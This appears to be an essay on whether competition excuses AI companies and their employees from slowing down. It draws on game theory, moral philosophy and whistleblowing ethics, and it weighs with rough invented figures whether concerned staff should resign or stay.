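A penalty works in either game. If a law takes 2 from any company that races, racing in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 3 against a careful rival and 0 against a racing one. Being careful is worth 4 and 1 in those same cases, so it is now the better choice whatever the rival does. The companies don't need to trust each other, as long as they expect the government to collect the penalty.

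Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes caution easier to sustain because rivals may later retaliate for racing or reciprocate care. Askell and colleagues note that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble an assurance game. They also warn that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single round, with less time to reward or punish what others did.

A company that says "we would slow down if the others did" is claiming to be in an assurance game, where it prefers the payoff of 4 it gets when everyone is careful to whatever it could get by racing ahead of a careful rival. Its only excuse for racing is then that it doesn't trust the others enough, and it has good reason to do something about that. It could let outsiders inspect its work, or publish a promise that takes effect when its competitors make the same one. If a competitor then signs and keeps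 its side, the company no longer has that excuse. Hobbes thought much the same about agreements in which one party has already performed. A company that would race even if all its rivals were careful can't blame its conduct on fear of them.

Inspection could make the race more dangerous if it reveals how capable each company is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because teams that know they are close have more reason to cut corners. Companies in an assurance game mostly need to know whether the others are keeping their safety promises. An inspector could report on that without revealing how close anyone is to the next breakthrough, although it may be hard in practice to report one without revealing the other.

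### When the company is the source of the risk

Competition is a much weaker justification if the company is endangering people. A taxpayer who keeps her money only fails to help someone, and Murphy's fair-share limit doesn't cover duties not to harm.

Other companies' failures often barely change the harm that one company does. Suppose five developers each create an independent 1% chance of disaster. Four of them together create a chance of about 3.94%, and the fifth raises it to about 4.90%. The fifth adds about 0.96 percentage points, compared with the full point it would add alone, so it can't dismiss its share of the danger because four others are already creating risk.

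A company might say that rivals would take over its work if it stopped, an excuse we don't accept in ordinary cases. Oliver, Edmundson's pickpocket, isn't entitled to keep stealing just because his neighbours would empty the same pockets if he stopped. If he should stop because his victims have a claim against him, his neighbours' plans don't cancel that claim. With a replacement rate of 100% and equally risky rivals, a company still has a reason to hold back if it thinks it has no right to expose people to the danger, but not if it only wants to reduce total danger.

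Ronald Green allows some exceptions. In *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991), he proposes five conditions for deciding when other people's bad conduct justifies joining in. One concerns unavoidable harm to the person who refuses, and Green accepts going out of business as an example. The harm must still be unavoidable after a fair look at the alternatives, so a company that could survive with a later launch and lower profits doesn't qualify.

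Another of Green's conditions covers cases where refusing would bring serious evils on people. This is the moral version of the −0.8 in the replacement table, and it would be the company's best argument if the facts supported it, because it rests on the interests of the people at risk. Green associates the condition with the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that their complicity prevented even worse suffering. He considers the logic valid but says the argument usually proved tragically mistaken on the facts. No AI company faces the compulsion those councils did, but the history is still a reason to be wary of anyone who is sure that their refusal would make things worse.

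Green also thinks people should consider what conduct their excuse would encourage if the public accepted it. If one AI developer could excuse itself by saying "our rivals are worse", every developer could, including the worst. In *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), Richard DeGeorge objected that people don't usually accept the "everybody's doing it" defence, and that children try it on their parents without success.

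Joseph Heath, a philosopher who works on business ethics, argues in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that competition can justify conduct that hurts a rival, because customers benefit from the contest. But he says firms should not profit from market failures such as pollution, even where the law lets them. On this view, an AI company may take a competitor's customers, but exposing bystanders to a catastrophe is much more like pollution.

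Hsieh (2020) suggests that businesses use the logic of double effect where laws have gaps or go unenforced. This logic distinguishes harm that people intend from harm that they only foresee. AI developers don't intend a disaster, but they still need a good enough reason to cause harm that they foresee, and avoiding second place is a weak reason if the harm is large.

A company can also argue that it is doing nothing wrong because it expects its work to save more people than it endangers. It may be right, but then it is no longer like a taxpayer waiting for a law. It thinks it should carry on anyway, and it would have to explain why it wants a law that would slow it down.

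### How much restraint is enough

A tax law sets how much people owe, and even those who think the rate is wrong can calculate their bill. AI developers have no such figure for how many weeks to test a model or how far to cut their training. Askell and colleagues define responsible development as keeping risks at levels most people would consider tolerable, based on evidence they would also accept. This definition is sensible, but two companies could apply it to the same model and disagree by a year about how long to test it.

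The race model doesn't give the figure either. In the model, the only drawback of safety for a team is that it may fall behind in the race, so the teams would do best as a group if they all chose complete safety. In reality, delay also postpones medicines and other benefits, so somebody has to decide how much delay to accept.

Without a figure for what a company owes, nobody can show exactly how far it has fallen short, which helps the company a little. But it also can't defend itself as a taxpayer can, by saying that it has paid what the law requires. If it delays a model by two weeks, it can't say that it has done its share, because the right delay might have been twenty weeks.

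A company that says the industry is moving too fast at least knows that the change needed is to slow down. It could begin by publishing the rule it would accept. Suppose it would support a law requiring 12 weeks of outside testing before each release but currently allows only four, a shortfall of eight weeks. Competition may give it good reasons not to close the whole gap alone, but those reasons are unlikely to justify all eight weeks for every model.

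A published figure would also make assurance easier. Askell and colleagues point out that when an agreement is vague, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. A rival can match a promise of 12 weeks more easily than a promise to be responsible.

### An employee doesn't go bankrupt by leaving

A company that loses its customers may close, and its managers have to think about everyone who depends on it. Green notes that a person's responsibilities to others in a firm can sometimes require him to go along with an undesirable practice. An engineer who resigns loses her salary and unvested equity, but she doesn't put anyone out of business, and she can usually find other work.

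Some employees could claim that leaving would bring something close to Hobbes's "certain ruin", perhaps because they have debts and few vested shares, or because they need the job to stay in the country. For a colleague with a million dollars in vested shares, leaving is expensive but far from ruinous. She also doesn't have a lead to protect, as her company does. If she spends a year in a quieter job, she may miss a promotion, but she can still work as an engineer afterwards.

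She also has an excuse that her company lacks, because she doesn't set its pace. She can't delay a launch or sign an agreement with a rival, and she isn't responsible for all the risk the company creates. The replacement rate in the table above doesn't apply to her, since it describes what rival firms do when a whole company holds back. What her colleagues and the next hire would do if she left has to be estimated separately.

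An engineer's motives still matter when her company faces competition. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated people who compete on an imperfect measure of success, such as profit or the number of papers they publish. Some of the losers drop out, and newcomers who resemble the winners replace them. Behaviour drifts towards whatever the measure rewards, but the drift stops at a level that depends partly on how much people care about the real goal. This is only a simulation, and it doesn't model AI companies, but it gives some reason to doubt an engineer who says that competition has already determined how her company will behave, whatever its staff think.

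## How the duty divides among regulators, firms and staff

An engineer who thinks AI development is too dangerous can say that safety is her managers' responsibility. Her managers can say that only a government can make every company slow down, and officials can say they rely on the companies to tell them what the models can do. Each is partly right, but nobody will act if everyone accepts these excuses.

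### Four grounds for holding someone responsible

Suppose a chemical works leaks into a river. The crew caused the leak by leaving a valve open. The operator of a dam upstream had nothing to do with it, but can release enough water to dilute the chemicals. The shareholders earned more because the company saved money on pipes, and the river inspector's job is to prevent leaks. People could reasonably ask something of each of them on a different ground: causing a risk, having the power to reduce it, profiting from it, and holding a role that includes dealing with it.

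The table applies these grounds to AI. Capability researchers make models more capable, and support staff include recruiters, accountants and cooks. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Group | Causes the risk? | Can reduce it? | Profits from it? | Does the role include safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and legislators | Only by permitting it | Yes, at every company at once | Hardly | Yes |
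| Executives | Yes, by setting the pace | Yes, at their own company | Heavily | Yes |
| Safety staff | Sometimes, by approving a release | They can warn, and occasionally block | Through pay and equity | Yes, it is the whole job |
| Capability researchers | Yes, directly | Over their own work | Through pay and equity | In part |
| Support staff | Very slightly | Very little | Depends on their equity | Rarely |

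Only executives have a strong entry in every column, so they have the least excuse for passing the duty on. Safety staff run tests that make a model safer, but a company may also need those tests before it can release the model. A tester who approves a release after tests she considers too short has contributed to the risk, although her colleagues may think of her as the careful one.

Each ground for the duty calls for a different response. Someone who causes a risk should stop or make the work safer, and someone with a safety role should at least say what she has found. Profiting from the work is mainly a reason to give up some of the gain. A receptionist who joined an AI company early may hold shares worth millions while adding almost nothing to the danger. It would make more sense for her to donate some of the shares than to resign.

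When regulators, firms and staff could each act on a safety risk, each has the full duty to do so. If three flatmates smell gas, each of them should turn off the tap, and they can split the cost of the repair afterwards. In the same way, a regulator's duty to act doesn't reduce the duty of an executive who could act today, although it may affect who should bear the cost.

The political theorist Elizabeth Cripps points out in *Individual Climate Justice Duties* (2020) that an influential person can often achieve more than others with the same personal sacrifice. A senior researcher whom journalists call for comment may achieve more in an hour than a junior colleague does in a month, so she can't excuse herself by showing that she and her colleague gave up the same amount of time.

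### The duty to help set up fair rules

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls describes a "natural duty of justice" that requires people to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. Where such institutions don't exist, people must help create them, at least when doing so wouldn't burden them too much.

Rawls calls the duty natural because people owe it to one another whether or not they have agreed to anything. He contrasts it with obligations, which people take on through voluntary acts, such as accepting a job. An engineer therefore has the duty even if her contract doesn't mention politics.

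The second part matters most to AI workers, because the rule that many of them want doesn't exist yet. But that part applies only if the missing rule is a matter of justice. Like Cohen's argument about equality, it therefore gives little reason to act to someone who thinks a slower industry would be wiser but not more just.

*The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances* (Valentini, 2021) notes that many philosophers use Rawls's natural duty of justice as a "normative bridge" from what institutions should do to what individuals should do when institutions fail. They have done less to spell out what the duty requires. Cripps is more specific in *Climate Change, Collective Responsibility and Individual Duties*. She assumes that most of us have a collective duty to tackle climate change and have failed to act on it, then considers three duties that a person might have as a result.

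The first is to mimic, which means doing now what a fair scheme would have required of her. A household can do this quite well by cutting its emissions to about what a fair limit would allow. An AI engineer can do little of it, because an enforced slowdown would mostly change when her company launches its models. She can spend as long on a security check as a good rule would require, or decline to approve a test that wouldn't meet such a rule. Her company can do far more, for example by observing the testing period it wants the law to impose.

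The second is to promote the scheme. An engineer could explain to legislators how an inspector might check a safety test, answer a regulator's consultation, or organise colleagues to ask their company to support a bill. The third is to relieve the harm directly, by doing safety research, reporting a dangerous flaw or paying for outside testing.

Cripps puts promotion first because it is the fairest, most efficient and most effective of the three, and she treats direct help as a supplement. Her reasons apply well to AI, where one rule can slow several companies that many individual acts would not, and also makes unwilling people do their part.

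Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, disputes the low rank that Cripps gives to mimicking. She argues that even an account that starts from collective responsibility, as Cripps's does, can give individuals a primary duty to cut their own emissions. The objection matters most for capability researchers, because campaigning for a rule can't be their whole duty when their daily work creates the danger that the rule is meant to limit.

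### Choosing what to do, and when to stop

Promotion covers more activities than any one person can do. Cripps suggests that people work with others who are already motivated, and choose tasks by considering what the whole effort needs, what they are good at, what they would have to sacrifice and what others are likely to neglect. They should also be ready to change their plans.

She imagines fifty people stranded on an island before a storm and twenty willing rescuers on the mainland. One large boat offers the best chance, but in some weather only several small ones would work. If nearly everybody rushes to repair the large boat, even a rescuer best suited to that work should probably prepare a small one instead. Similarly, if a thousand AI workers have signed an open letter and three are working out how to verify a limit on training, the next volunteer will probably add more by joining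 the three than by signing the letter.

Cripps admits that working all this out could use up the time a person has to give, and suggests relying on existing groups for some of the research, which seems sensible. An engineer can answer a consultation on a subject she knows without first having a theory of global AI governance.

Cripps limits the duty to what a person can do without unreasonable sacrifice. Cripps provisionally suggests that a duty to help doesn't require anyone to accept serious interference with a central human interest, even temporarily. A person would not have to break a leg, for example, or spend weeks away from her young children. By that standard, a worker could clearly be expected to give up some evenings and a manager's goodwill, but probably not the right to stay in the country. Cripps allows that the duty might demand much more if it comes from the rule against harming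 people, or if the emergency is comparable to a war.

### Why competition rarely excuses silence about the rules

The excuses companies make for racing because of competition mostly don't apply to campaigning for a rule. An engineer who spends her evenings explaining safety tests to a legislator's staff leaves no work undone for a rival to take over. Her company doesn't fall behind, and if she succeeds, the rule will bind its rivals too. She also doesn't need assurance that others will comply before she starts, because the rule is supposed to provide it.

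A worker can still have valid excuses for not supporting a law. A law in one country might give the lead to developers elsewhere, which is a good reason to seek an international agreement or to write the law so that it takes effect when other countries pass similar ones. If a bill is so badly drafted that it would do harm, she should oppose it and support a better one. If her employer would dismiss her for speaking, doing so may be a greater sacrifice than Rawls requires, though she could still help anonymously or give money.

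The duty takes so little effort that it is also easy to pretend to fulfil. Cripps discusses an argument by the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith that cutting emissions shows a willingness to accept regulation only if it requires a significant sacrifice. However, other people copy a lifestyle change more readily when it looks easy or enjoyable. An AI worker faces the same trade-off. Giving away a fifth of her shares might convince a senator that she is serious, but most of her colleagues would be more likely to follow her example if she asked them for an hour a week.

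### Whether engineers must accept greater sacrifices

A textbook chapter, *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, gives the familiar view that engineers have moral duties beyond those of the law and common morality. Kenneth Alpern reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary morality alone in "Moral Responsibility for Engineers" (1983). He argues that everyone should take due care to avoid contributing to serious harm, and that people who can contribute to greater harm must take greater care. A lorry driver carrying petrol must be more careful than a cyclist, although the same principle applies to both.

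Alpern holds that due care includes finding out what harm one's work may do, taking precautions, and being willing to make sacrifices to reduce the danger. Engineers must therefore be ready to make greater sacrifices than most people. On this view, a capability researcher owes more than a recruiter at the same company, even if neither has read a code of ethics.

Alpern argues that engineers have some control over what is built and sold, even though managers make the final decision. If the engineers had refused to submit a design that they had good reason to think dangerous, the managers would have had nothing to approve. This is true of the engineers as a group, but if only one refuses, the managers may give the task to someone else. Alpern also thinks that society can support engineers who refuse, through effective regulation, legal remedies, and professional organisations willing to use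 censure, boycotts and strikes. AI workers have little of that support, so they risk more by refusing than they would in a well-organised profession.

Richard De George set a lower limit in a 1981 article on the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. He thought that engineers in large companies should do their jobs well and report safety problems to management, but need not insist that management accept their judgement. He gave separate conditions for whistleblowing, which Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes in full. An employee may go public about the safety of a product if:

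1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. She has told her superiors about her concerns.
3. Her immediate superiors have not dealt with the problem, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

She has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong.
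5. She has strong evidence that publication will in fact prevent the harm.

The last condition is so demanding that an employee who thinks publication has a 30% chance of preventing many deaths would have no duty to speak. De George seems to have relaxed it later. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a teaching page on a case at Hughes Aircraft, summarises his 1990 version as requiring only a "reasonable chance of success". This seems the better rule when the harm would be very large.

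The third condition can also take too long to meet. If a company plans to release a model on Friday, an employee who first learns of a serious flaw on Wednesday may not reach the board in time. Channels to the board should at least become easier to find at companies that signed the White House accord, which calls for a board committee to oversee safety. De George's list also concerns going public. Telling a regulator in confidence exposes less of the company's information, so it is reasonable to ask less of employees beforehand.

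The conditions separate two kinds of complaint about AI. If a company has recorded test results showing that a model helps users make a weapon, and releases it while telling the public that it doesn't, an employee with those results could meet all five conditions. An employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast usually can't meet the fourth, because impartial and well-informed people still disagree about that and she has no document to settle it. Her duty about the pace is then mostly the one Rawls and Cripps describe, which doesn't require proof that her company has done wrong.

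### A professional code as protection from competition

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol unanimously recommended a delay. They feared that the rubber rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets would fail in near-freezing weather. According to *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992), the company's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, at first agreed with them. But the Space Center wanted to launch, and Lund's boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind, and the next morning the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board.

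Michael Davis used this case in "Thinking Like an Engineer" (1991) to explain what a professional code is for. He sees a code as an agreement among people who want to serve the same ideal, here safe and useful design. Without a code, an engineer can object to a dangerous job only on personal grounds, and her employer may treat her scruples as a defect and give the job to somebody less fussy. If every engineer puts safety first, the next engineer will also refuse, so she can refuse without simply being replaced. Luegenbiehl and Davis say that a code protects engineers from "certain consequences of competition".

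This is the kind of assurance described earlier, but among workers instead of companies. On Davis's view, it also explains what was wrong with Lund's decision. Lund relied on a practice that lets engineers say no, then made an exception for himself that he could not allow everyone else.

An engineer can't avoid the engineering profession's code by saying that she never agreed to it. According to Davis, in *ethics and engineering*, the profession holds that she committed herself to the code when she claimed to be an engineer. This argument is weaker in AI. A mathematician who trains models and calls herself a research scientist has never claimed to be an engineer, and she may not know that any engineering code exists.

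The lack of licensing doesn't by itself defeat the argument. Most American engineers had no licence when Luegenbiehl and Davis wrote, and their societies rarely disciplined anyone. Early codes also put little emphasis on the public, and the electrical engineers' code of 1912 made protecting the client or employer an engineer's first duty. The argument depends on a practice that most members of the profession actually follow. If most don't, Luegenbiehl and Davis concede, the code is a "dead letter" and Lund would have to rely on his private judgement.

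How many people must follow an informal code for it to work depends on the task. Suppose a company needs one signature to approve a release and can ask ten qualified people in turn. If each has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the company has about a 65% chance of finding someone who will sign. Even if each has a 99% chance of refusing, the company's chance is nearly 10%. But if a project needs 60 of the company's 100 researchers, it stalls if 41 refuse, at least until the company can hire replacements. An informal code is therefore more useful for large joint projects than for tasks that one willing person can finish.

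AI workers don't seem to have such a practice about pace. They disagree about whether fast development is dangerous, so a researcher who refuses can't assume her colleagues will also refuse. The evidence on codes in general isn't encouraging either. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, had little effect on decisions by software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies and found no discernible effect from merely having a code. Codes affected behaviour only when organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them.

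AI workers could still agree on a narrower rule, such as "Nobody here signs a safety report on tests she hasn't seen." A whole team could adopt it next week, and a manager would find it hard to argue with in public. A frightened engineer could also point to it when objecting, while a pledge to "develop AI responsibly" gives her very little to point to. The narrower rule would do little about the pace of the industry, but it would make one common way of cutting corners more difficult.

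### Whether safety should depend on workers' courage

Mittelstadt finds it "unacceptable" that the people AI affects should have to rely on such courage. He compares AI with medicine, where doctors share an aim, have long-established standards, know how to put principles into practice, and face penalties for negligence. AI developers lacked all of this when he wrote. Some might still behave well out of personal conviction, but often only by making a large personal sacrifice.

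In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) make the same complaint on behalf of the workers. In their example, developers discover that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing it may make it perform worse. They tell management, which may ignore them or threaten to replace them. The example combines stories the researchers heard from developers at conferences, so it shows that some workers face this choice but not how many. The paper concludes that present arrangements put the burden on developers "who cannot possibly do it".

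Both papers recommend licensing. Mittelstadt would start with developers of high-risk systems. Strümke and colleagues want a mandatory licence for anyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI, with national registers and a shared code. A developer who broke the code could lose her licence. Employers would struggle to replace a developer who refused to break it, because every other licensed developer would face the same penalty. Licensing would add the enforcement that Davis's agreement lacks.

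The proposal partly solves the workers' problem. The laws described earlier place duties mainly on companies, and none licenses individual AI researchers. But a licence protects only refusals that the code clearly supports, and a profession that can't agree on how fast is too fast will struggle to write a rule about pace. A company might also move the work to a country without licences, or give more of it to AI systems, which can't lose a licence. Strümke and colleagues argue that companies would escape their own dilemma if none of them could find developers willing to do unethical work. That would require every country with capable developers to take part, which would make the licence close to an enforced international arrangement.

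Mittelstadt also worries that codes for individuals direct attention to bad employees and away from bad organisations. Praise for brave employees could have a similar effect. If the public comes to expect that someone inside each company will raise the alarm, legislators may feel less urgency to send inspectors.

These are strong reasons to change the system, but they don't show that workers owe nothing until it changes. Suppose a seaside town saves money by not hiring a lifeguard, and a child gets into trouble in the water. A good swimmer on the beach can rightly complain that the town has left its job to her. She should still go in, unless the sea is so rough that she would probably drown.

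Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* discusses four conditions under which people must prevent harm they didn't cause. The need must be critical, and the person must be close enough to the situation, which largely means knowing about it. The person must also be able to help and be something like the last resort. These conditions come from a book on corporate responsibility by Simon, Powers and Gunnemann, who drew on the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The conditions don't depend on the familiar story that 38 neighbours watched and none called the police, which was exaggerated.

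An AI employee may know about a danger that nobody outside the company, including regulators, has heard of. Whether she is the last resort depends on what others are doing. If an inspector is already examining the problem, she can reasonably hand over what she knows and go back to work. If no inspector exists and her managers have dismissed the warning, the duty passes to her because the people with the primary duty have failed to meet it. Colleagues who know as much as she does relieve her of it only if one of them is likely to act.

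Cripps accepts Anja Karnein's view that other people's failure to do their part can change what a person has to do, but not the most that anyone can demand of her. Suppose that limit is a tenth of an employee's income, and her part under good rules would cost her a hundredth. If regulators and executives fail to do their part, she may owe the full tenth, but no more, even if solving the problem would take half her income.

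The limit also explains why "cannot possibly do it" is true of only some workers. When a junior developer with rent to pay and a colleague with millions of dollars in shares know about the same flaw, the colleague should be the first to sign the warning.

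## Whether one employee's sacrifice changes anything: the arguments for leaving and for staying

Signing a warning takes an employee ten minutes, but resigning can cost her years of pay. If someone equally good takes over a month later, the company loses only a month of her work.

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate who can't find work. George has poor health and small children, and his wife's job is putting a strain on the family. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague answers that the research will continue even if George refuses, and that the job will then go to a chemist who has no scruples and would do the work with more zeal.

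A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would tell George to accept the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and that even someone who came to agree with it should not find it obvious. He held that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions that we don't have for other people's. George has built his life partly around commitments such as his opposition to these weapons. Williams argued that George loses his integrity if he must drop these commitments whenever somebody else's plans make that useful.

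AI workers have had the same debate. The online post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges its readers to quit at once and includes a draft resignation email. A commenter replied with the older chemist's argument that a replacement would probably be almost as good at the research and care far less about the risk, so humanity may be better off if the worried employee stays. This may be true of some employees.

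### Replaceability and complicity

The philosopher William MacAskill defended this kind of reasoning in "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference" (2014), focusing mainly on people who take a lucrative job to give the money away. Suppose a job does 10 units of harm whoever holds it. One candidate would donate enough of her salary to do 30 units of good, while the next in line would donate nothing. If she takes the job, the world gains 30 units of good with no extra harm. MacAskill later became more cautious. In career advice written with Benjamin Todd, he said that taking a seriously harmful job is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem greater than the harm.

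Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that a person is accountable for what a group does when she intentionally takes part in it, even if her own part changed nothing. Kutz starts from the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Thousands of Allied airmen took part, and the firestorm would have killed about as many people if any one crew had stayed at home. If people were responsible only for the difference they made individually, hardly any of the airmen would be responsible for the deaths, which Kutz thinks can't be right.

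On Kutz's view, an engineer can't excuse herself on the grounds that someone else would take her job. But his principle applies only if the company is doing something wrong, and colleagues who believe its work will save lives don't accept that it is. The principle also doesn't determine how much an accomplice must give up, or whether she may stay to prevent something worse. It gives her a reason to leave even if she is certain to be replaced, but she still has to weigh that reason against the others.

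### An illustrative estimate

A rough estimate can show when replaceability matters. Suppose one company's work adds a total of 100,000 units of risk over the next two years. An employee who leaves deprives the company of her work, at least until someone replaces her. She also loses any influence she had inside the company, and she may influence people outside it by explaining why she left.

Let w be the risk from her share of the work, v the fraction of the two years her post is empty, and q her replacement's output divided by hers. The work lost when she leaves then reduces risk by w × [v + (1 − v)(1 − q)] units. All the numbers below are invented.

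| | Junior engineer | Hard-to-replace researcher | Safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from her share of the work | 20 | 500 | 50 |
| Time the post is empty | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Replacement's output compared with hers | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Risk removed through lost work | 2.5 | 275 | 20 |
| Risk added through lost influence | 3 | 50 | 200 |
| Risk removed through public effect | 0 | 30 | 60 |
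| **Net cut in risk if she leaves** | **−0.5** | **255** | **−120** |

If the researcher leaves, her post is empty for a quarter of the period, and for the rest of it her replacement does 40% less work than she would have. The company therefore loses 55% of her work, which removes 275 units of risk. She would need a great deal of influence inside the company to outweigh that by staying. On these figures, the safety lead should stay, because she prevents 200 units of risk that her successor would not.

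The junior engineer's total is so close to zero that she can't rely on its sign. If her influence were worth 2 units instead of 3, the estimate would favour leaving. Most employees' positions are probably closer to hers than to the other two. For them, any calculation matters less than what they would lose by leaving and Kutz's question of whether they want to take part in the work at all.

The commenter's point about careless replacements belongs in the row for influence. An employee who worries about AI is probably more worried than the person who would replace her, but this reduces risk only if it changes what she does at work. If she writes the same code her replacement would, her entry in that row is zero.

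### How the answer changes

Whether the safety lead should leave or stay depends mostly on whether anyone listens to her. If her managers overrule nearly everything she recommends, so that her influence is worth 40 units, leaving cuts risk by 40. If her influence is worth 80 units, the risk is the same whether she leaves or stays.

Her answer could also change because safety research often makes AI products better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method, which also made chatbots much easier to sell. If the safety lead's work speeds up the company enough to add 400 units of risk instead of 50, her departure removes 160 units through lost work, and the total becomes slightly positive, at 20.

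The researcher's 275 units shrink if rival companies take over the work that her company can no longer do. If equally risky rivals replace 90% of that work, only 27.5 units remain, and the net benefit of leaving falls to 7.5. None of the 275 would remain if she took the same work to an equally risky competitor. Doing useful safety research at a university or a government institute would add to the case for leaving.

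An employee can reduce the total amount of AI research by leaving, even if her own company can easily replace her. If the company hires a researcher from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy. The rival may fill it from a third company, but the industry remains one experienced researcher short until someone new enters the field.

"Someone else would do my job" is a weak excuse for top researchers to stay, even according to people who want them to stay. In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are "nearly irreplaceable". He mentions this because it gives them bargaining power if they organise, but it also means that losing them would hurt the company.

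The public effect of a resignation is the hardest to estimate. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he urged researchers at other labs to follow him (Fortune, 2026). If one resignation prompts five others, its effect is far greater than the loss of one person's work. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours says companies are scared that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent. That fear also gives influence to employees who stay and object loudly, so it doesn't settle whether they should leave.

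### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In autumn 2026, Alexander published "Against SURA", an attack on the idea that concerned people must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under SURA, as he defines it, employees who take the risks seriously should quit, whatever their role and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors. Similar demands apply to companies and countries.

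Alexander supports a global pause in AI development, which he calls Plan A, but he expects it to fail. His fallback is Plan C, which the blogger vitalik (2026) summarises in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Safety-minded companies would race to build as large a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, they would agree among themselves to pause and use the time to make one system safe. They would release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies caught up. If the careful employees have all quit by then, nobody will be there to carry out the plan.

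How much this matters depends on how well Plan C would work. Suppose a wave of resignations raises the chance of a global pause from 10% to 12%, and a pause would give a 95% chance of avoiding disaster. The resignations also make Plan C less likely to work. The table shows how far Plan C's chance of success can fall before the resignations do more harm than good.

| Chance that Plan C works if there is no pause | Largest loss worth accepting |
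|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 50% | 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 1.9 percentage points |

Alexander's estimate is close to the top row, at least for a well-run version of the plan. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which Alexander gives "a really good Plan C+" a chance above 90%. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months. Someone who agrees with Habryka has little to lose by encouraging resignations.

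thezvi himself is uncertain about Plan C and considers the need for a fallback to be Alexander's strongest point. But he separates what the world should do from what each person should do. The world as a whole should prepare for both plans, he says, though this may not be true of any particular individual or group. Some people can campaign for a pause from outside while others stay to work on safety. He also doubts that a few extra resignations would hurt Plan C, even if a complete exodus would.

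His starting point is closer to that of Williams and Kutz. He says anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue, and he fully rejects the excuse that someone else would do it otherwise. He accepts that a person might still decide to do the work after weighing the costs and benefits, but he thinks she shouldn't pretend it is innocent.

vitalik objects that any group could adopt Plan C's reasoning. A group that is sure of its own good intentions decides to build dangerous AI first, so that it has more room to act before the bad guys catch up. He finds this hard to tell apart from the openly nationalist case for racing, although Alexander states it much more thoughtfully. An employee who stays because her company is the careful one therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from its own staff, such as a launch it delayed at a real cost.

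Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects staying altogether. In an interview on Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she says she called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" for joining Anthropic. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she says. A good argument for her position is that respected safety researchers make a company look safer than it is, which helps it recruit and reassure politicians. A safety lead's presence could do a lot of harm in this way, and the estimate above doesn't include it. But if all such people refuse these jobs, the companies will still need someone to test their models, and may choose people who worry less.

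In "Ten people on the inside" (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research group Redwood Research, imagines a developer in a hurry whose leaders don't take the danger seriously. About ten employees do, and they can introduce only safeguards that take few resources and don't get in their colleagues' way. This argument for staying doesn't require a responsible company, which makes it more useful than most. But managers in a hurry may cancel even these safeguards, and some critics think he greatly overestimates what such a group could achieve.

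These ten people would also be working on safety. Their presence is not a reason for a colleague who trains larger models to stay, although she may believe that she too is "on the inside". SURA makes the opposite mistake by giving the safety lead and the capability researcher the same instruction. If the estimate is even roughly right, the two should often do different things.

The choice also doesn't have to be permanent. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of a pause by one company. In a better version, the company stops its capability research, moves those staff to safety or product work, and resumes if nobody else pauses. An employee could similarly ask to leave frontier training for six months and say what would bring her back. She would give up much less than by resigning, but if she moved to product work, she would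 still help bring in money for the next training run.

### What those who stay should say in public

Some people in the AI safety community ask researchers who stay at AI companies to say publicly that the AI race is too dangerous. Otherwise, outsiders may take their presence as a sign that all is well. The request seems reasonable, because a safety researcher can speak out without leaving her work, and doing so makes it harder for her to voice her worries only in private.

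Employees have replied that they already speak fairly openly, but some settings are riskier than others. A company may ignore a blunt social media post but insist on approving interviews. If an employee embarrasses it on a podcast, it may not let her appear on another, so she may achieve more by speaking carefully several times than by speaking bluntly once. This is a fair reason for tact, but it can become a reason never to say anything the company would dislike.

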